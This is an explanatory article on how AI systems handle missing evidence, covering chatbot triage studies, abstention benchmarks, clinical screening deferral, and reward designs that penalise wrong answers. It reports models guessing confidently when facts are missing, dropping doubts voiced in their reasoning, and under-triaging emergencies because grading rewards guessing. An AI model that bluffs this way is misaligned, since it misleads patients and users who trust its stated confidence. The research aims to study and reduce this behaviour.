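Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it in emergency departments, and chatbots now do it for people at home. A bank can hold a payment while it makes a phone call, but triage cannot postpone the decision about care, because leaving a patient at home is already a decision. An inconclusive verdict therefore needs a next question or test and a safe interim action, meaning one that protects the patient if a dangerous explanation turns out to be true.

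### A man with a tight chest

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a health chatbot that his chest has felt tight since breakfast. He spent yesterday moving boxes and thinks he pulled a muscle. The chatbot estimates a 3 percent chance of a heart attack. The diagnosis is inconclusive because a pulled muscle, acid reflux and a heart attack could all cause the tightness. Two hospital tests would help tell them apart: an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

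The choice between staying home and going to hospital is much clearer. Suppose a needless emergency visit has a loss of 1 and a heart attack missed at home has a loss of 200. With a 3 percent chance of a heart attack, staying home has an expected loss of 0.03 × 200 = 6, and going to hospital has an expected loss of 0.97. Going is better whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1/201, or about 0.5 percent.

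The chatbot could first ask whether pressing on his chest brings on the pain. A "yes" would suggest a muscular cause, but if it only lowers the chance to 1 percent, staying at home still has an expected loss of 2. The answer can't change the advice, so the chatbot should tell him to call an ambulance right away and ask its other questions while he waits.

For a 24-year-old with the same story, the chance might be 0.8 percent, and the same "yes" might lower it to 0.2 percent. Staying at home would then have an expected loss of 0.4, so this time his answer determines where he should go. The chatbot should ask the question immediately and tell him to call an ambulance if the pain spreads or he becomes breathless. If he doesn't reply, it should advise emergency care, because 0.8 percent is above the threshold.

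The older man's first tests may not settle the matter either, since troponin can take hours to rise after a heart attack. A doctor who is still unsure of the diagnosis keeps him in a monitored bed and schedules a repeat blood test.

### How chatbots misjudge urgency

Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the patient needs, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 short case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 responses. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that three physicians independently assigned each case one of four urgency levels, from non-urgent to emergency.

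ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 percent of the emergencies and over-triaged 65 percent of the non-urgent cases. It did well on the two levels in between. It recognized classic emergencies such as stroke, but it directed some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to less urgent care. Changing the threshold can't fix both kinds of error, because making the tool more cautious would reduce under-triage but increase over-triage.

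Missing evidence doesn't explain all of this. DHInsights reports that in a case of early respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. When the description played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were almost 12 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The man who blames his tight chest on moving boxes is playing down his symptoms in this way.

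Researchers disagree about how much of the failure is due to the model. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of the test contributes. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of triage advice for patients, points out that a single snapshot can't show whether a chatbot changes its advice as the patient discloses more. But a more realistic test can also produce worse results. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95 percent accuracy in the lab but did much worse when volunteers asked the questions, because of how the volunteers prompted them. The people who described legal problems from memory had a similar difficulty.

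A chatbot's confidence rating may not show which cases need a nurse. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave chatbots case descriptions that contained all the relevant information and required them to return one of four levels of urgency, a rationale, a next step and a confidence rating. They under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time, as they did in 95.6 percent of all their ratings. Sending the low-confidence cases to a nurse would therefore have caught none of those errors.

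*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026), a review of 27 studies, reports that developers of older symptom checkers generally accepted more false alarms to catch more emergencies. It also projects that AI-assisted triage in emergency departments might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more needless escalations per 10,000 visits. If the low ends of these ranges go together and the high ends go together, that is three or four needless escalations for each additional critical illness caught. With errors weighted as in the chest-pain example, that would be an excellent trade. But the projections rest on assumed thresholds and illness rates, and a needless escalation does more harm in a full department, where it delays someone else's care.

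### Whether models notice a missing fact

Many patients start with a complaint too vague to sort. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, the columnist Basu (2026) argues that AI systems can be good at finding someone at risk of a heart attack but fail a woman who says she is "just off". She needs a system that detects when it has too little information and responds with a good question.

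*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these abilities with a benchmark called MedAbstain. The researchers took about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and a commercial question bank. They had GPT-4.1-mini identify the fact most needed to answer each question correctly, then rewrite the question without it. They added an "abstain" option to both the original and rewritten questions.

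On the question bank, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, abstained on 1.4 percent of the complete questions and 3.0 percent of the incomplete ones. Its accuracy fell from 54 percent on the complete questions to 45 percent on the incomplete ones. Showing it worked examples, some with "abstain" as the right answer, raised its abstention rate on the incomplete questions to 8.6 percent. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model, abstained on 14.1 percent of both the complete and the incomplete questions. It was probably choosing almost at random, so a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model has detected missing information.

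Human annotators checked a sample of 49 incomplete questions and judged that a clinician would hold off on answering 38 of them. Qwen models abstained on only 5 of those 38. The annotators judged that a clinician could reasonably have answered the other 11 despite the deletion, and the models abstained on 2 of these. A benchmark that counted every edited question as inconclusive would therefore have mislabeled more than a fifth of this sample.

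The instructions may partly explain why the models did so badly. The prompt stated that exactly one option was correct and asked for a best effort, much as the standard Colorado prompt required a "clear determination". The study's models all date from May 2025 or earlier, so current models could do considerably better. Among the models tested, larger size and step-by-step reasoning helped little, and turning on Qwen's "thinking" mode made abstention slightly less common.

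Machcha and colleagues also report that offering an abstain option raised the models' uncertainty much more than deleting the key fact did. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they measured uncertainty by how many options a model must list to have a 90 percent chance of including the right one. A model guessing at random would have to list an average of 4.5 options out of five and 5.4 out of six, so adding even a useless option would make it look more uncertain.

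The earlier *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested the second ability, asking for what is missing, by turning medical exam questions into consultations. The model started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a simulated patient answered its questions from the full record. At each turn, the model could ask a question or commit to an answer.

Models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 were on average 11.3 percent less accurate, in relative terms, when they could ask questions than when they had to answer immediately from the same starting facts. GPT-3.5 scored 55.8 percent with the full record, 45.6 percent with the starting facts alone and 42.2 percent when it could ask. In most consultations the models asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked for things that weren't in the record, and these unhelpful exchanges made its answers less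 accurate. Removing the repeated questions and rewriting the dialogue as a paragraph raised its accuracy above its score without asking.

The best remedy separated the decision to stop asking questions from the diagnosis. Before each turn, the model wrote down its reasons and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times, and the system averaged the ratings. If the average was too low, the model asked another question. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 22.3 percent relative to the basic version and closed about half the gap between its accuracy with only the starting facts and its accuracy with the full record.

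The written reasons helped mostly by improving the model's questions. In one consultation, the model noted that the patient had listed medications but hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine.

Google has since had a chatbot take medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while physicians watched every chat, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a chat on the preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. That is encouraging, but zero stops in 98 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of about 3 percent, and the study had no comparison group.

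### How HealthBench grades hedging

A chatbot that answered every question with another question would look careful on incomplete cases but help nobody. OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025, checks both for needless questions and for answers given without enough information. It grades replies in realistic health conversations against physician-written criteria, adding points for what a reply should contain and deducting points for what it shouldn't.

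*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, lists seven themes for HealthBench, one of the benchmarks it includes. Two of the themes concern missing evidence. "Context-seeking" covers noticing that key information is missing and asking for the most informative piece. For example, if a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, the chatbot should ask what the child weighs. "Responding under uncertainty" covers hedging appropriately when information is incomplete or medical knowledge is uncertain.

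The second theme also includes conversations without uncertainty, where a hedged reply does worse than a plain one. If someone asks whether 39.5°C is a fever, the model should say yes. HealthBench also separates doubts that more information could resolve from doubts that it couldn't. In a delivery dispute, a missing delivery record could resolve the first kind, while the second kind remains after the courier has sent everything it has.

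An overall HealthBench score hides most of this, because it mixes these themes with others such as global health. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot hedges too much has to look separately at the conversations without uncertainty. HealthBench also grades only the model's last reply in each conversation, so it can reward a good question but can't show what the model would do with the answer.

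### When a photograph is ungradable

Eye clinics have long allowed an inconclusive verdict on images. Screening programs photograph the retina to catch damage from diabetes, called diabetic retinopathy, before it causes blindness. If a photograph is too dark or blurred to judge, the grader calls it ungradable.

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes, so screening results could take ten weeks. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy could in principle give one in ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor et al., 2020) describes how nurses used it in 11 clinics. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical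 AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the rejection rate in Thailand at 8 to 39 percent.

When the system rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a considerable burden for someone without a car or paid time off. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they could see no sign of disease. Referring these patients was a medically safe interim action, but whoever chose it had given almost no weight to the day of travel it required.

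During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's medical records and referred only patients who needed it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The specialist could often supply what the photograph lacked without the patient having to travel.

A referral can still be sensible when the image shows nothing useful. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* notes that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease, which is why programs typically refer them. A cataract, for example, clouds the lens and blurs the photograph. An unreadable photograph can therefore be evidence of disease, unlike the unanswered questionnaires in Michigan, which were almost no evidence of fraud. But a badly lit room can also blur a photograph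 of a healthy eye, so a screening system should report whether an image is dark, out of focus or clouded. The clinic can then retake the dark and out-of-focus ones.

The readers in that study called from 3 to 27 percent of images ungradable, depending on the reader. Whether an image is judged ungradable therefore depends partly on who reads it, and a nurse who disagrees with the software isn't necessarily wrong.

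One clinic system dealt with most of this by adding a test. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes 1,052 patients screened in primary care. When the AI couldn't grade a photograph, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops, took a new photograph and ran the AI again. Human readers also checked some images. For many patients, spending a few more minutes at the clinic for eye drops is much better than travelling to another one.

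*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger Thai study of Google's system, with 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system caught 91.4 percent of the sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the regional specialists who re-read every image as a safeguard. Both correctly cleared about 95 percent of the other patients. The program referred 31.5 percent of patients, but this total combines referrals for disease, poor vision and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many people were referred because of a bad photograph.

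### Leaving the uncertain scans to a doctor

A system can also withhold its opinion on a sharp image if the finding is unclear. Suppose it reads 10,000 mammograms, of which 60 show cancer. It clears the 6,000 with the lowest scores, flags the 300 with the highest, and refers the other 3,700 to a radiologist without giving an opinion. The radiologist reads far fewer scans, but those scans are harder to interpret. If 2 cancers are among the cleared scans, nobody will find them until the next screening or until symptoms appear.

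The two thresholds have to suit the clinic. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes running an AI reader at 12 London screening sites and adjusting its threshold during the study, while tracking how many women it would have called back. The system's readings didn't affect anyone's care, so the deployment tested whether the technology fitted into the clinics' work but couldn't show whether patients would do better.

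Researchers have mostly evaluated this kind of referral by simulation. They collect the AI's readings and the doctors' readings separately, then calculate what would have happened if the doctors had read only the referred scans. This assumes that a doctor who knows the AI has withheld its opinion will make the same decision as if there were no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases came from real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician first treated three patients alone, then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. For 125 clinicians, the AI showed every score, including wrong ones. For the other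 134, it replaced the wrong scores, and a few right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you". Those clinicians first had to confirm that the message implied nothing about whether the patient had the condition.

The results below cover only the conditions on which the AI would have been wrong, apart from the few right scores it also withheld:

| Setting | Right treatment decisions (%) | Needed treatments missed (%) | Needless treatments given (%) |
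|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 31 | 40 |
| AI shows its wrong opinion | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| AI withholds its opinion | 55 | 42 | 41 |

Withholding a wrong opinion prevented nearly all the extra needless treatment but did not reduce the missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken "defers to you" to mean that the condition was absent, even after confirming that it didn't mean that. Or they may have found the conditions with visible scores easier to keep in mind. Missed treatment is a bad error to leave in place for respiratory failure, because Jabbour and colleagues think undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

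The clinicians all did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of their later errors with it. The overall drop from 62 to 55 percent was not statistically significant, although the rise in missed treatments was. Experience with decision-support tools may also matter. The rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points with AI among clinicians who had used such a tool before and by 13 points among the rest, but the study was too small to establish that difference.

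If radiologists reacted the same way, a simulation would make the mammogram system look safer than it is. Suppose 18 of the 60 cancers are among the 3,700 referred scans. If the share missed rose by 11 percentage points, radiologists would miss about two more cancers, as many as the system missed by clearing scans itself. A hospital should therefore measure how its own radiologists read referred scans before it relies on the referrals for safety.

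An obvious change would be to reword the message. "The model defers to you" gives a doctor no reason for the deferral and no next step. A message such as "Heart failure not assessed because the X-ray is blurred; please examine for it" gives both. Jabbour and colleagues tested only the bare message, so it is still unknown whether a more detailed one would prevent the missed treatments.

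## Rewards that make guessing worse than inconclusive

In all four fields, researchers found models that gave definite verdicts on cases with missing facts. This is partly because of how developers score answers during training and testing.

### Why ordinary grading produces guesses

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or withheld one. Suppose a developer tests fraud verdicts this way, using old cases whose outcome is now known. In the coat case, the file has no delivery record, and the model puts the chance of fraud at 70 percent. Answering "fraud" then earns 0.7 points on average, "no fraud" 0.3 and "inconclusive" 0, so the model does best by answering "fraud". Even if it had no idea which verdict was right, guessing would earn more on average than "inconclusive", because a wrong guess isn't penalized.

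In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when grading gives one point or none, withholding an answer never has the highest expected score, whatever the model believes about the right answer. They compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, where one says when it is unsure and the other guesses. The guesser scores higher, so a developer who compares models by their scores will prefer it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

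A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still earns more than an inconclusive verdict whenever the search finds nothing. A test can remove it by including cases whose correct verdict is inconclusive, as the Colorado benchmark does. But most benchmarks that developers compete on cover subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, where nearly every question has an answer.

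### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise. The questions closest to an evidence gap leave out a necessary fact. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. The researchers made some of these by deleting everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems.

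How often models withheld a definite answer to unanswerable questions ranged from nearly always, on one set of famous unknowns, to almost never, on questions from the MediQ medical consultations. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was about as good at withholding as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models were more accurate, but when they should have withheld an answer, they did so 24 percent less often on average. This happened even in mathematics, where they often made up a number that the problem had left out. Their chains of thought frequently included doubts that were missing from their final answers.

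Both models had learned mainly by imitating written solutions, so right-or-wrong rewards may not be the cause of this. Tülu 3 provides better evidence about those rewards because its developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention became worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. On questions with missing context, however, it had already dropped sharply when the model learned to imitate example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples included too few questions with missing context. Changing the reward may therefore not be enough if the model learns from the rest of its training that every question has an answer.

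### Announcing a penalty in the prompt

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model that wrong answers lose points. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In each prompt, they told the model to maximize its expected score, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a deduction of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

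On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model answered "I don't know", whatever the penalty for errors. Their error rates ranged from 6 to 36 percent. With a 100-point penalty per error, even a model that is wrong only 6 percent of the time averages about −5 points per question, so it would have done better by never answering. The models also very rarely abstained on school mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, which were much harder for them, some models did abstain more when errors were penalized. GPT-4o withheld 5 percent of its answers without a penalty and 21 percent with a 100-point penalty.

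In one example from the study, DeepSeek-V3 had to calculate two people's later combined pay from their relative salaries and one person's later raise. It wrote that the other person's raise was unclear and that "I don't know" was safest given the 5-point penalty, but answered $99,076.92 anyway. The benchmark marked this wrong. However, $99,076.92 is exactly the total if both people got the same 40 percent raise, so the model may have lost points because the answer key was wrong.

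Newer models do better on a related test. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes an index of factual reliability that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the index in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Artificial Analysis now lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

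Some of this progress comes from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got about 22 percent wrong and declined to answer about 10 percent, so it still guessed on roughly two-thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

The index tests memory for facts. To test how models handle missing information, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, report results for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on mathematics problems from AbstentionBench. The three models never withheld an answer on a complete problem, but they withheld one on only 62 to 68 percent of the incomplete problems and answered the rest, which had no answer. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 53 incomplete problems, so the differences between the models mean little. More recent models also have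 trouble with incomplete files, as Claude Opus 5 did on the Chinese legal consultations.

### The three-way reward

A developer can also put the error penalty, λ, into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The three-way reward gives +1 for a right verdict, 0 for an inconclusive one and −λ for a wrong one.

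Suppose the model's preferred verdict has a probability c of being right. Deciding earns c − λ(1 − c) on average, and returning inconclusive earns 0. Deciding is therefore better when

c − λ(1 − c) > 0, which means c > λ/(1 + λ).

This is the decision threshold. With λ = 1 the model should decide when it is more than 50 percent sure, with λ = 3 when it is more than 75 percent sure, and with λ = 19 when it is more than 95 percent sure. With λ = 0 the threshold is 0 and the model should always decide, as under ordinary grading.

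Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold instead. They want benchmark makers to set a confidence threshold t, tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. (For t = 0.75 their paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds because the harm of an error depends on the application, which the maker of a general benchmark can't know. An operator setting up one adjudicator knows the application and can calculate the penalty from the harm an error would do.

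Let C be the cost of a particular error and R the cost of an inconclusive verdict. A right verdict costs nothing, so the three outcomes are worth 0, −R and −C. Adding R to each gives R, 0 and R − C, and dividing by R gives 1, 0 and 1 − C/R. Neither step changes which verdict is best for the case. The penalty is therefore

λ = C/R − 1.

In the coat case, a wrong accusation costs 100, a missed fraud 20 and an inconclusive verdict 5. The penalty is 100/5 − 1 = 19 for a wrong accusation and 20/5 − 1 = 3 for a wrong clearance:

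| Verdict | Reward if she committed fraud | Reward if she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | +1 | −19 |
| No fraud | −3 | +1 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 0 |

At a 70 percent chance of fraud, accusing her earns 0.7 − 19 × 0.3 = −5 on average, clearing her earns 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8, and returning inconclusive earns 0. The thresholds are the same as under the cost rule.

The two verdicts need different penalties. If λ is 3 for both, the model will learn to accuse a customer who is 80 percent likely to be guilty, with an expected loss of 20, when returning inconclusive would have a loss of 5. If λ is 19 for both, it will return inconclusive on a customer who is 90 percent likely to be honest, although clearing her has an expected loss of 2. The published experiments described here all use one penalty for every wrong answer, which is suitable for exam questions but not for accusations.

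R also varies between cases. If the courier has no more records to send, an inconclusive verdict carries a loss of 13, as in the earlier example, and the penalties fall to about 6.7 and 0.5. A developer who uses the same λ for every file will train a model that requests records nobody has.

Heavy penalties also need accurate labels. If 5 percent of the guilty customers in the training data are mislabeled "honest", a model that accuses only guilty customers will still lose 19 points on one accusation in 20. Its average reward per accusation is 0.95 − 19 × 0.05 = 0, the same as for never accusing anyone. The doubtful answer key in the salary question would cause the same kind of problem in training.

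### Comparing several answers to one question

The training experiments below all use versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other. The advantage of an answer is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

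Suppose a model judges one file three times and returns one right, one wrong and one inconclusive verdict. With λ = 1, the rewards are 1, −1 and 0. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.82, so the advantages are 1.22, −1.22 and 0. Under a right-or-wrong reward, which gives +1 for a right verdict and −1 for anything else, the rewards are 1, −1 and −1. The advantages are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so training discourages the inconclusive verdict as much as the wrong one.

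The effect on the inconclusive verdict depends on what else is in the group:

| Three sampled verdicts | Advantage of inconclusive, right-or-wrong reward | Advantage of inconclusive, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong, one inconclusive | −0.71 | 0 |
| Two wrong, one inconclusive | 0 | 1.41 |
| Two right, one inconclusive | −1.41 | −1.41 |

Training with the three-way reward encourages "inconclusive" on files the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on files the model usually gets right. Training with the right-or-wrong reward never encourages "inconclusive".

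With λ = 19, one right, one wrong and one inconclusive verdict earn 1, −19 and 0, which gives advantages of 0.76, −1.41 and 0.65. Training therefore encourages the inconclusive verdict almost as strongly as the right one. This can contribute to collapse, a training failure in which the model ends up withholding almost every answer.

GRPO also can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Granite, a 2-billion-parameter model, said "I don't know" on 0.03 percent of open-ended mathematics questions before training, and never after training with a reward of −0.25 for that answer. To fix this, the researchers first trained the model to imitate examples in which a random 30 percent of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it said "I don't know" on 39 percent of questions.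 Its wrong answers had fallen from 54 to 26 percent, but its right answers had also fallen, from 46 to 35 percent. An adjudicator that always picks a side may need a similar first step, preferably using examples marked "inconclusive" because the evidence is insufficient, not at random.

### The two rewards in a direct comparison

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained the same model with each reward. They used Llama 3.1 8B and factual questions from a benchmark called CRAG, and gave the model retrieved documents that might contain the answer. The three-way reward had λ = 1. The results are percentages of all questions:

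| Training | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and nearly eliminated abstention. The three-way reward halved the wrong answers but reduced right answers by 3.7 percentage points. It avoided more than five wrong answers for each right answer lost, which is worthwhile unless wrong answers are almost harmless.

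The difference was largest on a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong, while the one trained with the three-way reward withheld an answer on 84.5 percent and got the rest wrong. Wei and colleagues also tested questions that name two candidates, such as which of two things is larger. These resemble a choice between "fraud" and "no fraud", because a model can always pick one. The untrained model got 39.8 percent of them wrong, compared with 16.5 percent for the model trained with the three-way reward. Withheld answers rose only from 10.7 to 14.6 percent, so most of the improvement came from more right answers.

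The researchers also varied the reward for withholding an answer, keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a reward of −0.5 the model withheld 15.4 percent of its answers, and with +0.5 it withheld 33.7 percent. They conclude that 0 is best, but they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is equivalent to scoring with λ = 1. A reward of +0.5 for withholding is equivalent to λ = 3. When a wrong answer loses three points, the model trained with +0.5 does best, averaging about 0.03 points per question compared with −0.02 for the model trained with 0. Neither does noticeably better than a model that never answers. The shop's penalty for a wrong clearance is also 3, so a model this unreliable would be of little use there.

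Wei and colleagues refined the three-way reward by rewarding "I don't know" on questions beyond the model's knowledge. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked it as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. This worked slightly worse than the plain three-way reward. They suspect that the marks went out of date as the model learned during training.

### What happens as the penalty rises

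Mohamadi and colleagues call their version of the three-way reward Reinforced Hesitation, and trained separate models at different values of λ. Their first test used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and logic puzzles in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who lies.

With λ = 0 the model always answered and was wrong about 15 percent of the time. With λ = 1 it withheld answers to about 60 percent of the hard puzzles but only 10 percent of the easy ones, and its error rate fell to 2 or 3 percent. With λ = 10, more than 99 percent of the answers it gave were right. About a quarter of the way into training, that model withheld answers to 97 percent of even the easy puzzles, but it later recovered. With λ = 20 the model ended up withholding every answer.

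The results on hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark were less dramatic. These are percentages for Qwen3.5-4B, a somewhat larger model:

| λ | Right | Withheld | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 | 95.8 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 avoids about six wrong answers for each right one lost. Raising it from 5 to 10 loses between seven and eight right answers for each wrong one avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error is about ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

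Training with the intended penalty didn't always produce the model that scored best under that penalty. When an error lost 2 points, the model trained with λ = 1 scored slightly higher than the one trained with λ = 2. When an error lost 5 points, the model trained with λ = 2 came out ahead. A developer should therefore train models at several penalties and compare them using a penalty that reflects the real consequences of errors.

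Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models withheld answers to the right problems by giving those problems to the model trained with λ = 0. It solved 88.5 percent of all the problems, but only 33.6 percent of those that the λ = 1 model tended to withhold and 75.2 percent of those that the λ = 10 model withheld. The 75.2 percent is below the 91 percent confidence that λ = 10 requires for an answer, so the λ = 10 model was not overcautious by that standard.

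Withholding every answer is sometimes a training failure and sometimes the right response to the penalty. On the puzzles, λ = 20 sets a threshold of 95 percent, and the model trained with λ = 10 gave answers that were right more than 99 percent of the time. The λ = 20 model would have earned points by giving those answers, so its training had failed. On a set of medical exam questions, a model trained with λ = 10 also withheld almost everything. But none of the medical models was right more than 87 percent of the time when it answered, so withholding was close to the best it could do. With a penalty of 19, a fraud model whose accusations are right at most 90 percent of the time should likewise learn never to accuse anyone.

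How much a model withholds also depends on how accurate it is. Jha and colleagues trained two models on medical questions with the equivalent of λ = 1. Granite, which got 47 percent of answers right before training, withheld 78 percent of its answers afterwards. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which started at 68 percent, withheld 16 percent. When they raised the reward for "I don't know" from 0 to 0.3, Granite withheld 100 percent and Qwen 41 percent. The test had only around 100 questions, but the differences are large. As with SPEC, an operator who changes the underlying model has to test again.

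Mohamadi and colleagues hoped that one model could handle several penalties if the prompt stated the current one. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased the share of answers this model withheld by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points when a separate model was trained for each penalty. A shop whose costs change would therefore need to retrain its model, or train it to report its confidence and set the threshold for answering afterwards.

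The researchers also used abstention to route questions. They asked the λ = 10 model first and, if it withheld, passed the question to the models trained with λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0, in that order. On MATH, this method got 90 percent of answers right with an average of 1.6 attempts, almost as good as a majority vote over 16 attempts by the λ = 0 model. On the puzzles, asking the λ = 1 model again whenever it withheld, up to 64 times, raised its share of correct answers from 77.5 to 92.5 percent.

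Both methods make sense when the file contains the answer but the model has failed to work it out, as with the coat that went out in one of three parcels. They would be harmful when the delivery record is missing, because a less cautious model still wouldn't have the record, and asking 64 times would mainly produce more guesses. An operator should use such routing only after something else has established that the file is complete.

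### Adjusting the reward to the difficulty of the question

The plain three-way reward gives a withheld answer 0 points whether the question is easy or hard for the model. TIAR, Pan and colleagues' method, instead bases this reward on difficulty, which it estimates from the group of answers that GRPO has already sampled. If n₊ of them are right and n₋ are wrong, the model's success rate when it answers is s = n₊/(n₊ + n₋), and the reward for withholding is 1 − 2s. This is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

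Putting this number directly into the GRPO formula raises the group's mean reward on hard questions, which lowers the advantage of the rare right answers that most need reinforcing. When Pan and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. TIAR therefore first calculates the advantages from the ordinary three-way reward, then adds 1 − 2s to the advantages of the withheld answers.

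Suppose the model attempts a question eight times, answering correctly once, answering wrongly four times and withholding its answer three times. Its success rate on the five answers it gave is 0.2, so the adjustment is +0.6. This raises the advantage of a withheld answer from 0.54 to 1.14 and leaves the advantages of right and wrong answers unchanged. If four answers had been right and one wrong, the advantage of a withheld answer would have fallen from −0.54 to −1.14.

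In both examples, the adjustment pushes in the direction GRPO was already pushing. It always does, because withheld answers have a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The model should still answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, as with λ = 1. TIAR therefore strengthens an existing signal but doesn't make the model more cautious about serious errors.

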